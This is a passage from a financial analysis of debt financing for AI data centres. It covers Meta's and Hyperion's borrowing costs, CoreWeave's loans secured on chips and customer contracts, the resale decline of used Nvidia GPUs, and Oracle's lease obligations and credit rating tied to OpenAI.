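Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026) linked the increase to the large amount of new debt from AI companies. Meta's rating had not fallen, so a weaker tenant does not explain it. 李, in *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*, cites a Bank of America count of $270 billion of AI-related corporate debt by early July, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. Investors who already hold a lot of debt tied to Meta or AI may want a higher return before buying more, even if the tenant is as reliable as before. These projects seem to have needed a tenant with good credit to borrow at all, but the supply of similar debt had a large effect on their borrowing costs.

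Hyperion's bonds had lost all of their early gains by July 2026, falling to about 96 cents on the dollar just before the El Paso sale. Assuming level repayments, that price gives a yield of about 7 per cent, which fits with 李's report that they traded about half a point below the El Paso bonds. Pimco and the other original buyers therefore had a small paper loss on whatever they still held, before counting the interest they had received.

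Meta also builds outside such ventures. In July 2026 it announced that it would expand Hyperion to five gigawatts, at a total cost of more than $50 billion, and Quartz (2026) reports that Meta alone will own the new part. Meta also rents from developers that borrow on their own credit. According to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*, one of them, CleanSpark, had to offer investors big concessions.

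Meta also had to pay more to borrow through its ordinary bonds. In April 2026 it sold another $25 billion, and nearly all of the six parts paid a higher spread than in October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Orders peaked at $96 billion. In November Meta returned for at least $20 billion more, and the banks first offered the 30-year part at about 2.5 percentage points above Treasuries, according to 凤凰网's *Meta时隔六个月重返债市拟募资200亿美元* (2026). A year earlier, the opening offer on its 40-year bonds had been 1.4 points. Even if the final spread was a little lower, Meta was by then paying roughly as much to borrow in its own name as Beignet had paid in 2025.

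## CoreWeave's loans secured on chips

Meta also rents chips from CoreWeave, which has borrowed against Meta's promise to pay and against contracts with OpenAI, Microsoft and others. Between July 2023 and December 2026, CoreWeave arranged eight such loans, with combined limits of about $34 billion. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly made by Nvidia. Comparing the loans gives some evidence of what a customer's credit is worth to a lender, because the customers change while the company behind the loans and the type of collateral stay the same.

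CoreWeave's own credit is weak. In 2025 Fitch rated it BB-, three notches below investment grade (*Fitch awards first-time ’BB-’ rating to CoreWeave, $1.5 billion senior notes included*). In the first quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $2.08 billion, paid $536 million in net interest and lost $740 million (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*, 2026).

### One loan from start to finish

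CoreWeave borrows through delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), in which lenders commit a sum at the start and pay it out in steps as CoreWeave installs equipment. One example is the $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, called DDTL 4.0, which CoreWeave (2026) describes at length in its first-quarter report.

The loan starts with a customer contract. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) valued the Meta contracts behind DDTL 4.0 at $19 billion or more. CoreWeave's contracts are mostly take-or-pay, so the customer must pay for any capacity CoreWeave makes available, even if the customer doesn't use it.

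CoreWeave then sets up a subsidiary as the SPV. The lenders take a first claim on the subsidiary's shares and nearly everything it owns, and the loan is non-recourse, with narrow exceptions.

The parent sells the chips to the subsidiary, which pays for them partly with the loan. According to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the loan agreements, DDTL 4.0 covers up to 90 per cent of the equipment's cost. If CoreWeave borrows the full $8.5 billion, the equipment must therefore cost at least $9.4 billion, and CoreWeave has to find about $0.9 billion itself. It can draw the money until June 2027 and pays 0.5 per cent a year on whatever it has not drawn. It had drawn $1.3 billion by the end of March 2026 and owed $4.6 billion by the end of September.

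Once the chips are running, Meta's payments go into an account set up for the deal. Interest and principal come out of that account before CoreWeave receives anything. The subsidiary must also keep enough in reserve to cover about three months of debt payments and running costs. If CoreWeave seriously breaches the customer contract or goes bankrupt, a "cash trap" stops any surplus from leaving the subsidiary.

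CoreWeave repays the principal monthly, with the last payment in March 2032. Equal payments over five years at 6 per cent would total about $10 billion, roughly half the value of the Meta contracts. The other half has to cover electricity, space, staff and CoreWeave's profit. After the last payment, the subsidiary owns the chips free of debt. If the subsidiary defaults before then, the lenders can take it over and sell the chips or look for another customer.

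Moody's rated DDTL 4.0 A3, three notches below Meta's own Aa3, whereas S&P rated Hyperion's bonds only one notch below Meta. The wider gap probably reflects the risk that CoreWeave fails to deliver. At Hyperion, Meta owes its full rent even if the buildings are late. Under its contract with CoreWeave, Meta pays for services it receives and can recover its prepayments after a long enough delay (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). OpenAI's contract lets it end an order after events outside CoreWeave's control cause a 30-day delay. These lenders therefore need a customer that can pay and CoreWeave, or a replacement, to keep the machines running.

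### The eight loans

CoreWeave quotes the interest on these loans as a margin over SOFR (the secured overnight financing rate), a benchmark for overnight borrowing against US Treasuries. The table gives the effective rate, which includes fees, where it is more informative than the margin.

| Loan | Date | Size | Interest | Final repayment | Rating | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | July 2023 | $2.3 billion | 15% effective | March 2028 | – | not disclosed |
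| DDTL 2.0 | May 2024 | $7.6 billion | 11% effective; SOFR + 13.00 points on contracts with customers below investment grade | August 2030 | – | a mix |
| DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 4.00 | August 2030 | – | OpenAI |
| DDTL 2.1 | September 2025 | $3.0 billion | SOFR + 4.25 | March 2031 | – | Microsoft and OpenAI (reported) |
| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 | A3 / A (low) | Meta (reported) |
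| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.50 | late 2031 | Ba2 / BB+ | two firms below investment grade |
| DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.50 | September 2031 | Ba2 / BB+ | Anthropic, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading (reported) |
| DDTL 4.5 | December 2026 | $4.35 billion | SOFR + 3.00 | late 2032 | A- expected from Fitch | Meta |

CoreWeave owed about $17.6 billion on the first seven loans at the end of September 2026. The parent guarantees most of this debt, but not DDTL 4.0 or the obligations of one of the two borrowers under DDTL 3.0. CoreWeave also describes DDTL 4.5 as non-recourse. With Meta as the customer, lenders have twice lent without the parent's guarantee and still charged less than on the other loans.

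### What the customer's credit changes

The terms of DDTL 2.0 depended on the customer's credit rating. The loan financed up to 90 per cent of the equipment for investment-grade customers and up to 60 per cent for others, so for every $1 billion of equipment CoreWeave had to put in at least $100 million for an investment-grade customer and at least $400 million for any other. Borrowing against contracts with customers below investment grade carried a margin of 13 percentage points, which meant an interest rate of about 18 per cent at the time. The effective rate on the whole loan was 11 per cent, which suggests that CoreWeave borrowed little on those terms.

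DDTL 2.1 also varied the size of the loan with the customer. It covered 90 per cent of the cost for one class of contract and 75 per cent for another, which press reports identified as Microsoft's and OpenAI's respectively. But its interest margin was a quarter of a percentage point higher than on the OpenAI loan two months earlier. Microsoft's far stronger credit seems to have let CoreWeave borrow more against each chip without lowering the interest rate.

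Several things changed between one loan and the next, so no pair of loans isolates the customer perfectly.

| Comparison | Change in margin | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker customers in DDTL 2.0 (May 2024) to OpenAI in DDTL 3.0 (July 2025) | down 9.00 points | lenders' greater familiarity with CoreWeave and with chips as collateral; OpenAI's growth |
| Meta in DDTL 4.0 (March 2026) to two weaker customers in DDTL 5.0 (May 2026) | up 2.25 points | mainly the customers |
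| DDTL 5.0 (May 2026) to DDTL 5.5 (August 2026) | up 1.00 point | shorter contracts, different customers, a weaker market |
| Meta in DDTL 4.0 (March 2026) to Meta in DDTL 4.5 (December 2026) | up 0.75 points | a weaker market and CoreWeave's weaker finances |

The best estimate of how much a customer's credit affects the interest rate comes from comparing DDTL 4.0 and DDTL 5.0, which CoreWeave arranged within two months of each other with fairly similar maturities. CoreWeave (2026) described the customers behind DDTL 5.0 as large and "non-investment grade", and lenders charged 2.25 percentage points more than on DDTL 4.0, or about $70 million a year on $3.1 billion. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the parent company guaranteed DDTL 5.0, which should have lowered its rate.

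Most of the fall in margins between 2024 and 2025 had a cause other than customers' credit ratings. OpenAI had no investment-grade rating in July 2025, yet CoreWeave borrowed against OpenAI's contract at less than a third of the margin that DDTL 2.0 set for customers without one. By then CoreWeave had been repaying loans for two years and had more lenders to choose from. It named ten banks in the group behind DDTL 3.0. The benchmark rate, SOFR, fell from above 5 per cent in mid-2024 to around 4 per cent now. This reduced the total cost of borrowing but does not explain the narrower margins, which are charged on top of SOFR.

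CoreWeave did not disclose the customers behind its first loan, DDTL 1.0, but in 2024 Microsoft supplied more than half of its revenue, and two customers together supplied 77 per cent (Garfinkle, 2025, *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*). If Microsoft's payments supported much of the early borrowing, lenders still charged 15 per cent on a loan that depended on one of the most creditworthy companies in the world, because they had little experience of chips as collateral in 2023.

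The two Meta loans show a smaller move in the other direction. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that CoreWeave paid 0.75 percentage points more in December 2026 than in March, for the same customer and nearly the same rating. Meta was also paying more on its own bonds by then. Investors still ordered more than $10 billion of the new loan, and the banks cut the margin from 3.25 percentage points to 3.00 during the sale, according to *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (金融界, 2026).

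### A five-year loan on three-year contracts

CoreWeave's earlier loans generally relied on customer contracts that lasted as long as the debt. DDTL 5.5 runs until September 2031, but the contracts behind it last only about three years on average. CoreWeave may renew them or rent the chips to somebody else, within limits set by the loan agreement. For roughly the last two years of the loan, lenders depend on contracts that CoreWeave has not yet signed.

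The loan's pricing suggests that lenders were more cautious than CoreWeave (2026) implied when it presented the longer maturity as a sign of "lender confidence in long-term GPU demand". The banks first offered the loan at 4.25 to 4.5 points over SOFR and 99 cents on the dollar, close to the terms of DDTL 5.0. The final terms were 5.5 points and, according to press reports, 97 cents. At that price, CoreWeave receives about $2.52 billion and owes $2.6 billion. The extra discount adds roughly 0.7 points a year to the lenders' return, because they are repaid gradually. Some of the increase must reflect the general rise in borrowing costs that summer, so it is hard to say how much lenders charged for the gap in the contracts.

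CoreWeave has not published the repayment schedule, so these figures are rough. If it draws the full $2.6 billion and makes equal monthly payments from February 2027 at about 9.5 per cent interest, and if all the contracts end in December 2029, it would still owe about $1.1 billion at that point. The loan covers at most 70 per cent of the equipment's cost, so the equipment must have cost at least $3.7 billion. To be repaid, lenders would need the equipment to sell for about 30 per cent of its original price, or to earn enough rent to cover payments of about $0.7 billion a year.

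The agreement gives lenders some protection against a shortfall. Starting no later than the end of 2026, the borrower must keep its debt service coverage ratio at 1.35 or higher. CoreWeave, the parent company, also guarantees the loan, but if it could not find new customers for these chips, it would probably be struggling to fill its other data centres too.

DDTL 2.0 accounts for short contracts by raising CoreWeave's payments whenever the cash due under signed contracts would fall below 1.4 times the remaining debt service. CoreWeave therefore has to repay more while its customers are still bound by their contracts. It repaid $1.85 billion in the first half of 2026 and $394 million in the third quarter. DDTL 5.5 instead follows a percentage schedule fixed at signing.

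### How fast chips lose value

Second-hand prices give one indication of what lenders could recover. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected eBay prices for two older Nvidia chips. The V100, released at $10,000 in May 2018, had fallen 99.4 per cent to $60 by March 2026. The A100, released at $12,000 in May 2020, had fallen 84.2 per cent to $1,900.

They fitted the prices with the curve

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

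where P₀ is the launch price, t is the number of months since release, τ sets how long the decline takes and β sets its shape. With β equal to 1, a chip would lose the same percentage of its remaining value every month. With β above 1, the percentage grows as the chip ages. They estimated a τ of 48.3 and a β of 2.43 for the V100, and 61.7 and 4.66 for the A100. The curves imply the following values.

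| Time since release | V100, share of launch price | A100, share of launch price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 61% | 92% |
| 4 years | 37% | 73% |
| 5 years | 18% | 42% |
| 6 years | 7% | 13% |

On these curves a chip keeps much of its value for three or four years and then loses it quickly. This would suit a lender who gets most of the principal back early. If CoreWeave bought its chips a year after their release, they would be four years past release when three-year contracts ended. Chips that followed the A100's path would then be worth 73 per cent of their launch price, far more than the 30 per cent in the DDTL 5.5 example. Chips that followed the V100's path would be worth 37 per cent, which would leave little room for selling costs or for the fall in prices from selling $3.7 billion worth of equipment at once.

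The early part of both curves is the least reliable. Cao and colleagues had no prices for the first three to four years, because data centres had not yet begun to sell these chips in bulk, so the three-year figures in the table are extrapolations. The curves fit the prices almost perfectly, but probably more because there were so few prices than because the decline is predictable. The prices also come from listings for small quantities and cover only two chips, in their low-memory versions. Cao and colleagues give a used price of $18,500 for a newer chip, the H100, a little under 60 per cent of its list price of about $32,000 in 2024.

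Lenders usually prefer keeping the chips in place to selling them, because chips that somebody wants to rent are worth more where they are. The evidence on rental demand is much more favourable. In August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive described its capacity as "sold out", and the company had $104 billion of signed business still to deliver (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). In November CoreWeave said it was charging more than $40 million a year per megawatt on short contracts, compared with $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years.

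These rents would leave the DDTL 5.5 lenders a wide margin. At the equipment costs that Van Nieuwerburgh and Foxconn give for a large site, $3.7 billion buys roughly 115 to 130 megawatts. The remaining debt payments would come to $5 million or $6 million a year per megawatt. If power and space cost another $3 million, a rent of $8 million or $9 million would cover both. Rents could therefore fall by more than half from the current long-contract rate and still cover the debt payments and running costs.

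However, customers are paying these rents while computing is scarce. A customer who pays $40 million for a short contract when a five-year one costs half as much presumably expects rents to fall, or doubts that it will need the capacity for that long. CoreWeave accepts the lower rate, which suggests that it does not count on today's prices lasting either, though it also gets cheaper loans against long contracts. By 2030 the chips will compete with newer ones that do more work with the same electricity. Cao and colleagues kept their used V100s running for a year, but the chips used so much more energy per unit of output that they made economic sense only where power was cheap. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, an old chip also uses electricity that a new one could use more profitably.

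Rents and resale prices therefore support lending for somewhat longer than three years, at a higher cost to the borrower. But they provide little evidence of how the chips would hold their value in a market with spare capacity, because there hasn't been one since lenders began to accept these chips as collateral. A lender who doesn't want to bear that risk can ask a third party to support the resale value, as Broadcom has done for chips leased to Anthropic.

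### What CoreWeave pays without a customer's credit

CoreWeave also sells unsecured notes, which give investors a claim on the parent company but no chips or customer contracts as collateral. Comparing their cost with that of the loans gives the strongest evidence that lenders consider the customer's credit as well as CoreWeave's.

| Date | Loan and its cost | CoreWeave's unsecured notes |
|---|---|---|
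| July 2025 | against OpenAI's contract: 9%, including fees | 10%, including fees |
| March and April 2026 | against Meta's contract: 7%, including fees | 9.75%, before fees |
| November and December 2026 | against Meta's contract: a little under 7.5% | 17.9%, the market yield on the notes sold in April |

In July 2025 the collateral and OpenAI's contract cut CoreWeave's borrowing cost by only about one percentage point. In April 2026 CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of notes at 9.75 per cent, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026), which advised on the sale. By 25 November those notes traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded 17.9 per cent. Another set, due in 2032, yielded about 16 per cent, as 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026) reported. The yield on the April notes had risen eight points in seven months, while the margin on a loan secured on Meta's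 contract had risen 0.75 points. Meta's five-year notes yielded 5.85 per cent in November, so the loan cost about 1.5 points more than Meta's borrowing and about 10 points less than CoreWeave's.

Meta accounts for only part of that gap. The loan has chips as collateral and CoreWeave repays it in instalments, which would make it cheaper than the notes whoever the customer was. The loans also make the notes riskier, because each subsidiary's cash goes to its own lenders first and noteholders depend on what is left. Each new loan gives its lenders first claim on another customer's payments.

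The parent must still pay for the part of the equipment that the loans do not finance, the interest on its notes and its overheads. In the first nine months of 2026, $14.5 billion of the $25.9 billion increase in CoreWeave's debt came from ordinary and convertible notes. In November the company ruled out new unsecured debt at current yields (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), even though quarterly revenue had grown by 168 per cent to $3.66 billion. It plans to rely more on loans against contracts and on customers' prepayments, of which it expected about $9 billion within three months. In December it announced more than $3.6 billion of share sales, most of them to Jane Street, one of its customers.

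CoreWeave must repay $11 billion of principal in 2027. The yield on its notes implies that investors see a substantial chance it will miss some payments. This matters for DDTL 5.5 because CoreWeave's guarantee supports the loan after the customers' contracts run out.

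## Oracle's data centres for OpenAI

CoreWeave has weaker credit than some of the customers whose contracts support its loans. Oracle is in the opposite position, because it has an investment-grade rating and OpenAI, its largest AI customer, has no rating. Banks and funds have lent tens of billions of dollars for sites that OpenAI will use because Oracle signed the leases. In July 2026 S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade step, citing Oracle's dependence on OpenAI as one reason.

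### Who pays whom

OpenAI buys computing from Oracle. Oracle leases buildings, with their power and cooling, from developers such as Crusoe at Abilene in Texas, Vantage in Texas and Wisconsin, Related Digital in Michigan and Stack Infrastructure in New Mexico. The developers borrow against Oracle's promise to pay rent. The sites are part of Stargate, a building programme led by OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

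Oracle normally buys the chips itself. On the *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call* in December 2025, executives said that most of the company's capex goes on equipment, which it buys late in construction so that the chips start earning revenue soon after it pays for them. Equipment makes up about two-thirds of a campus's cost, so lenders to the developers finance the smaller part and Oracle has to raise the rest on its own credit.

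| Who pays | Who receives it | Usual length | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | up to 5 years | OpenAI's revenue and the money it raises |
| Oracle | the developer | 15 to 19 years | AI customers' payments and Oracle's software business |
| The developer | banks and funds | 3 to 5 years for a typical construction loan | Oracle's rent, then a refinancing |

Oracle owes its rent whether or not OpenAI pays, so a site's lenders lose money only if Oracle fails too or the site never opens. Oracle's bondholders and shareholders bear the risk that OpenAI stops paying.

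They also bear the risk that OpenAI pays in full and then leaves. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to 31 May 2026, lists $638 billion of contracted revenue still to be earned, about 80 per cent of it expected within five years, and $260 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun. If the rent were level over 17 years, those leases would cost about $15 billion a year, and roughly $200 billion would still be unpaid in May 2031. By then only about $130 billion of today's contracted revenue would be left, and it would also have to cover electricity, staff and equipment. Oracle therefore needs customers to renew, or new ones to replace them, for about a decade after the present contracts end.

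### The New Mexico site

The New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, shows how such a lease works when a site runs into trouble. Oracle's commitment to rent the campus helped secure about $18 billion in loans from about 20 banks in 2025, according to *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026). The developer, Stack Infrastructure, is owned by Blue Owl, whose funds also own most of Hyperion. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, or about 14 per cent of the $21 billion of debt and equity.

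Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) gives some of the deal's terms, citing a person familiar with the matter. Oracle cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances and is responsible for the cost of the debt. Blue Owl earns 9 per cent a year on its equity during development and expects about 11 per cent once the site is finished. The lease is stricter than Meta's at Hyperion, which Meta can leave after four years if it pays any shortfall in the property's value.

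In the summer of 2026, New Mexico's land commissioner rejected part of the project's plans. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses to claim relief from a contract because of events outside its control. Oracle cited possible delays in securing power, although the source told Reuters that the contract makes Oracle responsible for power.

The site should open in 2028. If it opens late, Oracle will keep paying a lower, development-stage rent until it opens, and the full rent will start later but run for as long as planned. The two yields imply that a year's delay would cost Blue Owl about $60 million of income on its $3 billion, though the higher income would then continue for a year past the planned end.

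The banks have more at stake. If the source is right, Oracle covers their interest during a delay. But the delay postpones the refinancing that should repay their principal. The new lenders would then judge Oracle's credit in 2029 or 2030, when it may be weaker than in 2025.

The development-stage rent also seems to conflict with Oracle's statement on its December earnings call that it pays nothing on these leases until the developer delivers a finished data centre. New Mexico may be an exception, or Oracle may not count the early payments as rent.

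Oracle said the project was on schedule. It also said the notice was not an exit and that both sides remained aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets, however, thought Oracle now saw enough risk to want legal protection.

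A portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management told Peck that Oracle would not want to pay rent on a site that did not yet exist. Oracle's bondholders benefit if it can postpone rent, but the site's owners and lenders would prefer it to pay on time. An investor who holds both Oracle's bonds and the site's debt has less protection than the two separate contracts suggest.

### What Oracle owes

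| Oracle, year to 31 May 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bonds, loans and other borrowings | $129.5 billion |
| Liabilities for leases already running | $37.9 billion |
| Leases signed but not yet begun | $260 billion |
| Cash and marketable securities | $31.9 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $32.0 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $55.7 billion |
| Free cash flow (operating cash flow less capex) | –$23.7 billion |

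The first two rows add up to about $167 billion, close to the $168 billion of debt that 鲍's *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* quotes from the Financial Times. Borrowings alone rose by $37 billion in a year.

The $260 billion of leases is not yet on Oracle's balance sheet because the leases have not begun. When they do, Oracle will have to record nearly all of the rent, because it has signed for 15 to 19 years, whereas Meta records only four years of rent at Hyperion. If the rent is level over 17 years and is discounted at 5.7 per cent, the rate Oracle applies to its existing leases, the new liability would be about $160 billion. Oracle's debt and lease liabilities would then nearly double by 2029, to about $330 billion, even if it borrowed nothing more.

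Oracle disclosed that it had also directly guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing, due in September 2026.

S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted revenue, or roughly $320 billion. *AI Patient Zero*, by the credit analyst Dubitsky (2026), puts OpenAI's share at about 45 per cent of a later total of $664 billion, or about $300 billion. The share may have fallen slightly because Oracle has signed other large customers. In December 2025 Oracle named Meta and Nvidia among the customers behind a $68 billion rise in contracted revenue. If the $300 billion is spread over five years, OpenAI would still have to pay Oracle an average of $60 billion a year, while 鲍 puts annualised revenue for the leading labs at $40 billion or more.

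### Why S&P cut the rating

S&P underestimated how much Oracle would spend. In September 2025 it affirmed Oracle's BBB rating with a negative outlook and forecast capital spending of up to $38 billion for the fiscal year to May 2026, rising above $60 billion in fiscal 2028, according to *Oracle's credit ratings affirmed amid AI infrastructure expansion* (2025). Oracle spent $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026 and then said it would spend $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027. BondbloX attributes the increase to more expensive components and new contracts.

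S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB- on 9 July 2026, with a stable outlook. It did so partly because most of the revenue from the spending will arrive years later, and partly because Oracle's business is changing. According to PPC Land, S&P expected cloud infrastructure to grow from 27 per cent of revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60 per cent in fiscal 2028. Cloud infrastructure depends on a few very large customers and on chips that age quickly, whereas Oracle's older business sells databases and other software to a wide range of companies, which tend to renew every year.

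S&P also called OpenAI a "key credit risk", as The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reports. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would be left with a great deal of capacity it could not easily fill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own services and have more money in reserve. S&P accepted that OpenAI's failure would hurt them badly too, according to 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*.

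A rough calculation shows how much protection Oracle's lease gives a site's lenders in that case. Oracle's EBITDA, its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, was about $30 billion in fiscal 2026. If every new site opened and then stood empty, Oracle would owe about $15 billion a year in extra rent and at least $4.6 billion in interest, leaving about $10 billion for tax, debt repayments and everything else. The true figure would be lower, because OpenAI and other AI customers already contribute some of the $30 billion. Oracle could probably keep paying rent for a while if it stopped buying chips and cut its dividend, which cost $5.8 billion that year, but it would be unlikely to keep an investment-grade rating.

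The three main rating agencies disagree about how close Oracle is to a junk rating. Ranganathan's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* gives their positions as of August 2026.

| Agency | Rating | Steps above junk | What could lead to a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB-, stable outlook | 1 | debt that stays above 4.5 times EBITDA |
| Moody's | Baa2, negative outlook | 2 | no fixed ratio reported; it expected debt to approach 5 times EBITDA temporarily |
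| Fitch | BBB | 2 | debt that stays above 3.5 times EBITDA, or above 4 times with rents included |

S&P put Oracle's ratio at 3.6 in May and expected it to peak at 4.4 within two fiscal years. At that peak, earnings 2 or 3 per cent below forecast would take the ratio past 4.5, but S&P would downgrade Oracle only if the ratio stayed above that level. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have ratios below 1.

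Some critics think S&P still rates Oracle too highly. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argues that the agency's figures justify a junk rating. Dubitsky calculates a ratio of 9.3 and says the rating is six notches too high. Oracle's borrowings alone are about 4.3 times its EBITDA, so a ratio of 9.3 presumably includes much of the rent on sites that have not opened. Comparing that rent with last year's earnings makes Oracle look worse than it should, because the sites will bring in revenue once they open. But about half of the contracted revenue depends on OpenAI, so counting all of it means relying on an unrated company. S&P allows for the growth but leaves very little room for results to fall short, which seems more reasonable than either extreme.

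### What a cut to junk would do

Another downgrade by S&P would probably force only some cautious investors to sell Oracle's bonds right away. Funds whose rules require an investment-grade rating from S&P would have to sell, but many bond indexes use the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so Oracle would stay in them while Moody's and Fitch both kept it at investment grade. If a second agency also cut Oracle to junk, the forced selling would be much larger, since Oracle is one of the biggest bond issuers outside the financial sector, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. A Morgan Stanley analyst told investors in July that a fall to junk was a medium-term risk rather than an immediate one.

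A downgrade would have little direct effect on Oracle's existing debt. Nearly all of its bonds pay fixed interest, and about 70 per cent of its borrowings fall due after May 2031. The interest on a $10 billion credit line and a $5.1 billion bank loan varies with Oracle's credit rating, but only within narrow ranges. Even if Oracle drew the whole credit line and moved from the best terms to the worst on both, the extra cost would be less than $90 million a year. The credit line also requires EBITDA of at least three times net interest, and on the fiscal 2026 figures Oracle had nearly eight times.

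A downgrade would hurt Oracle when it takes on new debt, because insurers and pension funds would buy fewer of its bonds. Oracle still has to pay for most of its planned capital spending. S&P has already cut Oracle's short-term debt rating from A-2 to A-3, which reduces the number of investors willing to buy that debt.

A downgrade of Oracle to junk would also hurt the developers, because the rating of their debt depends largely on Oracle's. Ranganathan reports that $14 billion of debt issued for the Michigan campus is explicitly linked to Oracle's rating. After such a downgrade, investors who bought this kind of debt as a safe, long-term asset would hold a junk bond on a building with one tenant. Oracle has told investors that a lower rating could affect the terms of its data-centre leases.

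Electricity suppliers also care about the rating, because a utility that builds power lines for one large customer faces much the same risk as the customer's landlord. Shortly before the downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data-centre operators in the area served by We Energies, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service.

### How lenders have reacted

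A credit default swap is a form of insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. In November 2025, the yearly fee for insuring Oracle's debt was under 0.6% of the amount insured, according to Dubitsky. It reached 2.15% in the summer of 2026, an 18-year high, when the fees for Oracle's large rivals were around 0.8%. By 12 November 2026 it was about 3%, or $300,000 a year to insure $10 million.

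If investors expected to lose 60 per cent of their money in a default, a fee of 3 points would imply a default probability of at most 5 per cent a year, and probably less, because part of the fee is a risk premium. Banks that have lent to Oracle's landlords may buy this insurance to protect themselves, which would raise the fee even if nobody's opinion of Oracle had changed.

Oracle's bond yields were a similar warning, because investors were already demanding returns more typical of junk bonds from a company that all three agencies rated investment grade. The bonds yielded 7 to 8 per cent in August. In late September Peck reported that bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. At that price, the largest of Oracle's 2055 issues, which pays 5.95 per cent, yields about 8 per cent.

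Banks that make very large loans usually plan to sell parts of them to other investors, but the New Mexico loan has become hard to sell at full price. Dubitsky cites reports that it traded at 90 cents on the dollar. At that price, the lenders would have a paper loss of $1.8 billion on the full $18 billion, though a price from a few trades may not apply to the whole loan. If the loan has three or four years left, the discount adds about three to four percentage points a year to a buyer's return. The discount probably reflects the delays in New Mexico as well as Oracle's weaker credit. A bank that can sell only at a loss has less room to lend to the next site.

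In December 2025, before the downgrade, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl had pulled out of funding the $10 billion Michigan site over worries about Oracle's spending and debt. Blue Owl told Reuters that its decision had nothing to do with Oracle's debt. The developer still went on to raise the $14 billion tied to Oracle's rating.

### Customers that pay for the chips

Oracle has responded by raising money from shareholders and asking customers to pay earlier. In February 2026 it announced that it would raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity, and that it did not expect to issue bonds beyond that plan during the calendar year. It sold $25 billion of bonds and $5 billion of preferred stock that converts into ordinary shares, then sold $20 billion of ordinary shares between June and August (Oracle, 2026). Half of the money therefore came from equity, which shifts some of the risk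 from lenders to shareholders.

The change in customer contracts may matter more. Oracle's contracted revenue rose by about $115 billion in roughly the first five months of 2026. Oracle reported that most of the contracted revenue it added in those five months came from large AI contracts in which the customer either paid for the chips in advance or supplied them. The vast majority of new contracts in the following quarter had the same terms, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. Oracle expects customers to cover up to $25 billion of its capex in fiscal 2027, which would leave about $70 billion for Oracle to fund.

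These terms probably have little effect on the largest contracts with OpenAI. Oracle's contracted revenue jumped from $138 billion in May 2025 to about $455 billion by that August, before Oracle described the new approach. Most of OpenAI's commitment seems to date from that period, so Oracle may still have to buy many of the chips for it.

Prepayments also make Oracle's cash flow look stronger for a time, but customers that pay early will pay less later, when Oracle still has to provide the service. Operating cash flow reached a record $23 billion in the quarter to August 2026, partly because customers had paid in advance, yet free cash flow was still –$5 billion. Oracle accounts for some prepayments partly as loans and records interest on them.

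Oracle declined to comment to Ranganathan, but it has told investors that it is committed to keeping its investment-grade rating. It says demand exceeds supply and its newest contracts do not require it to raise more capital. Some bondholders accept these assurances. A portfolio manager at Neuberger Berman called Oracle's balance sheet the most strained in the sector but expected the company to manage its debts to protect the rating.

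When a customer supplies the chips, Oracle does not have to borrow to buy them or bear the loss in their value as they age, but it still owes rent on the building for 15 to 19 years. Oracle warns in its annual report that if customers do not renew, it may be unable to re-let the space on acceptable terms, or at all.

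## Google's guarantees for data centres used by Anthropic

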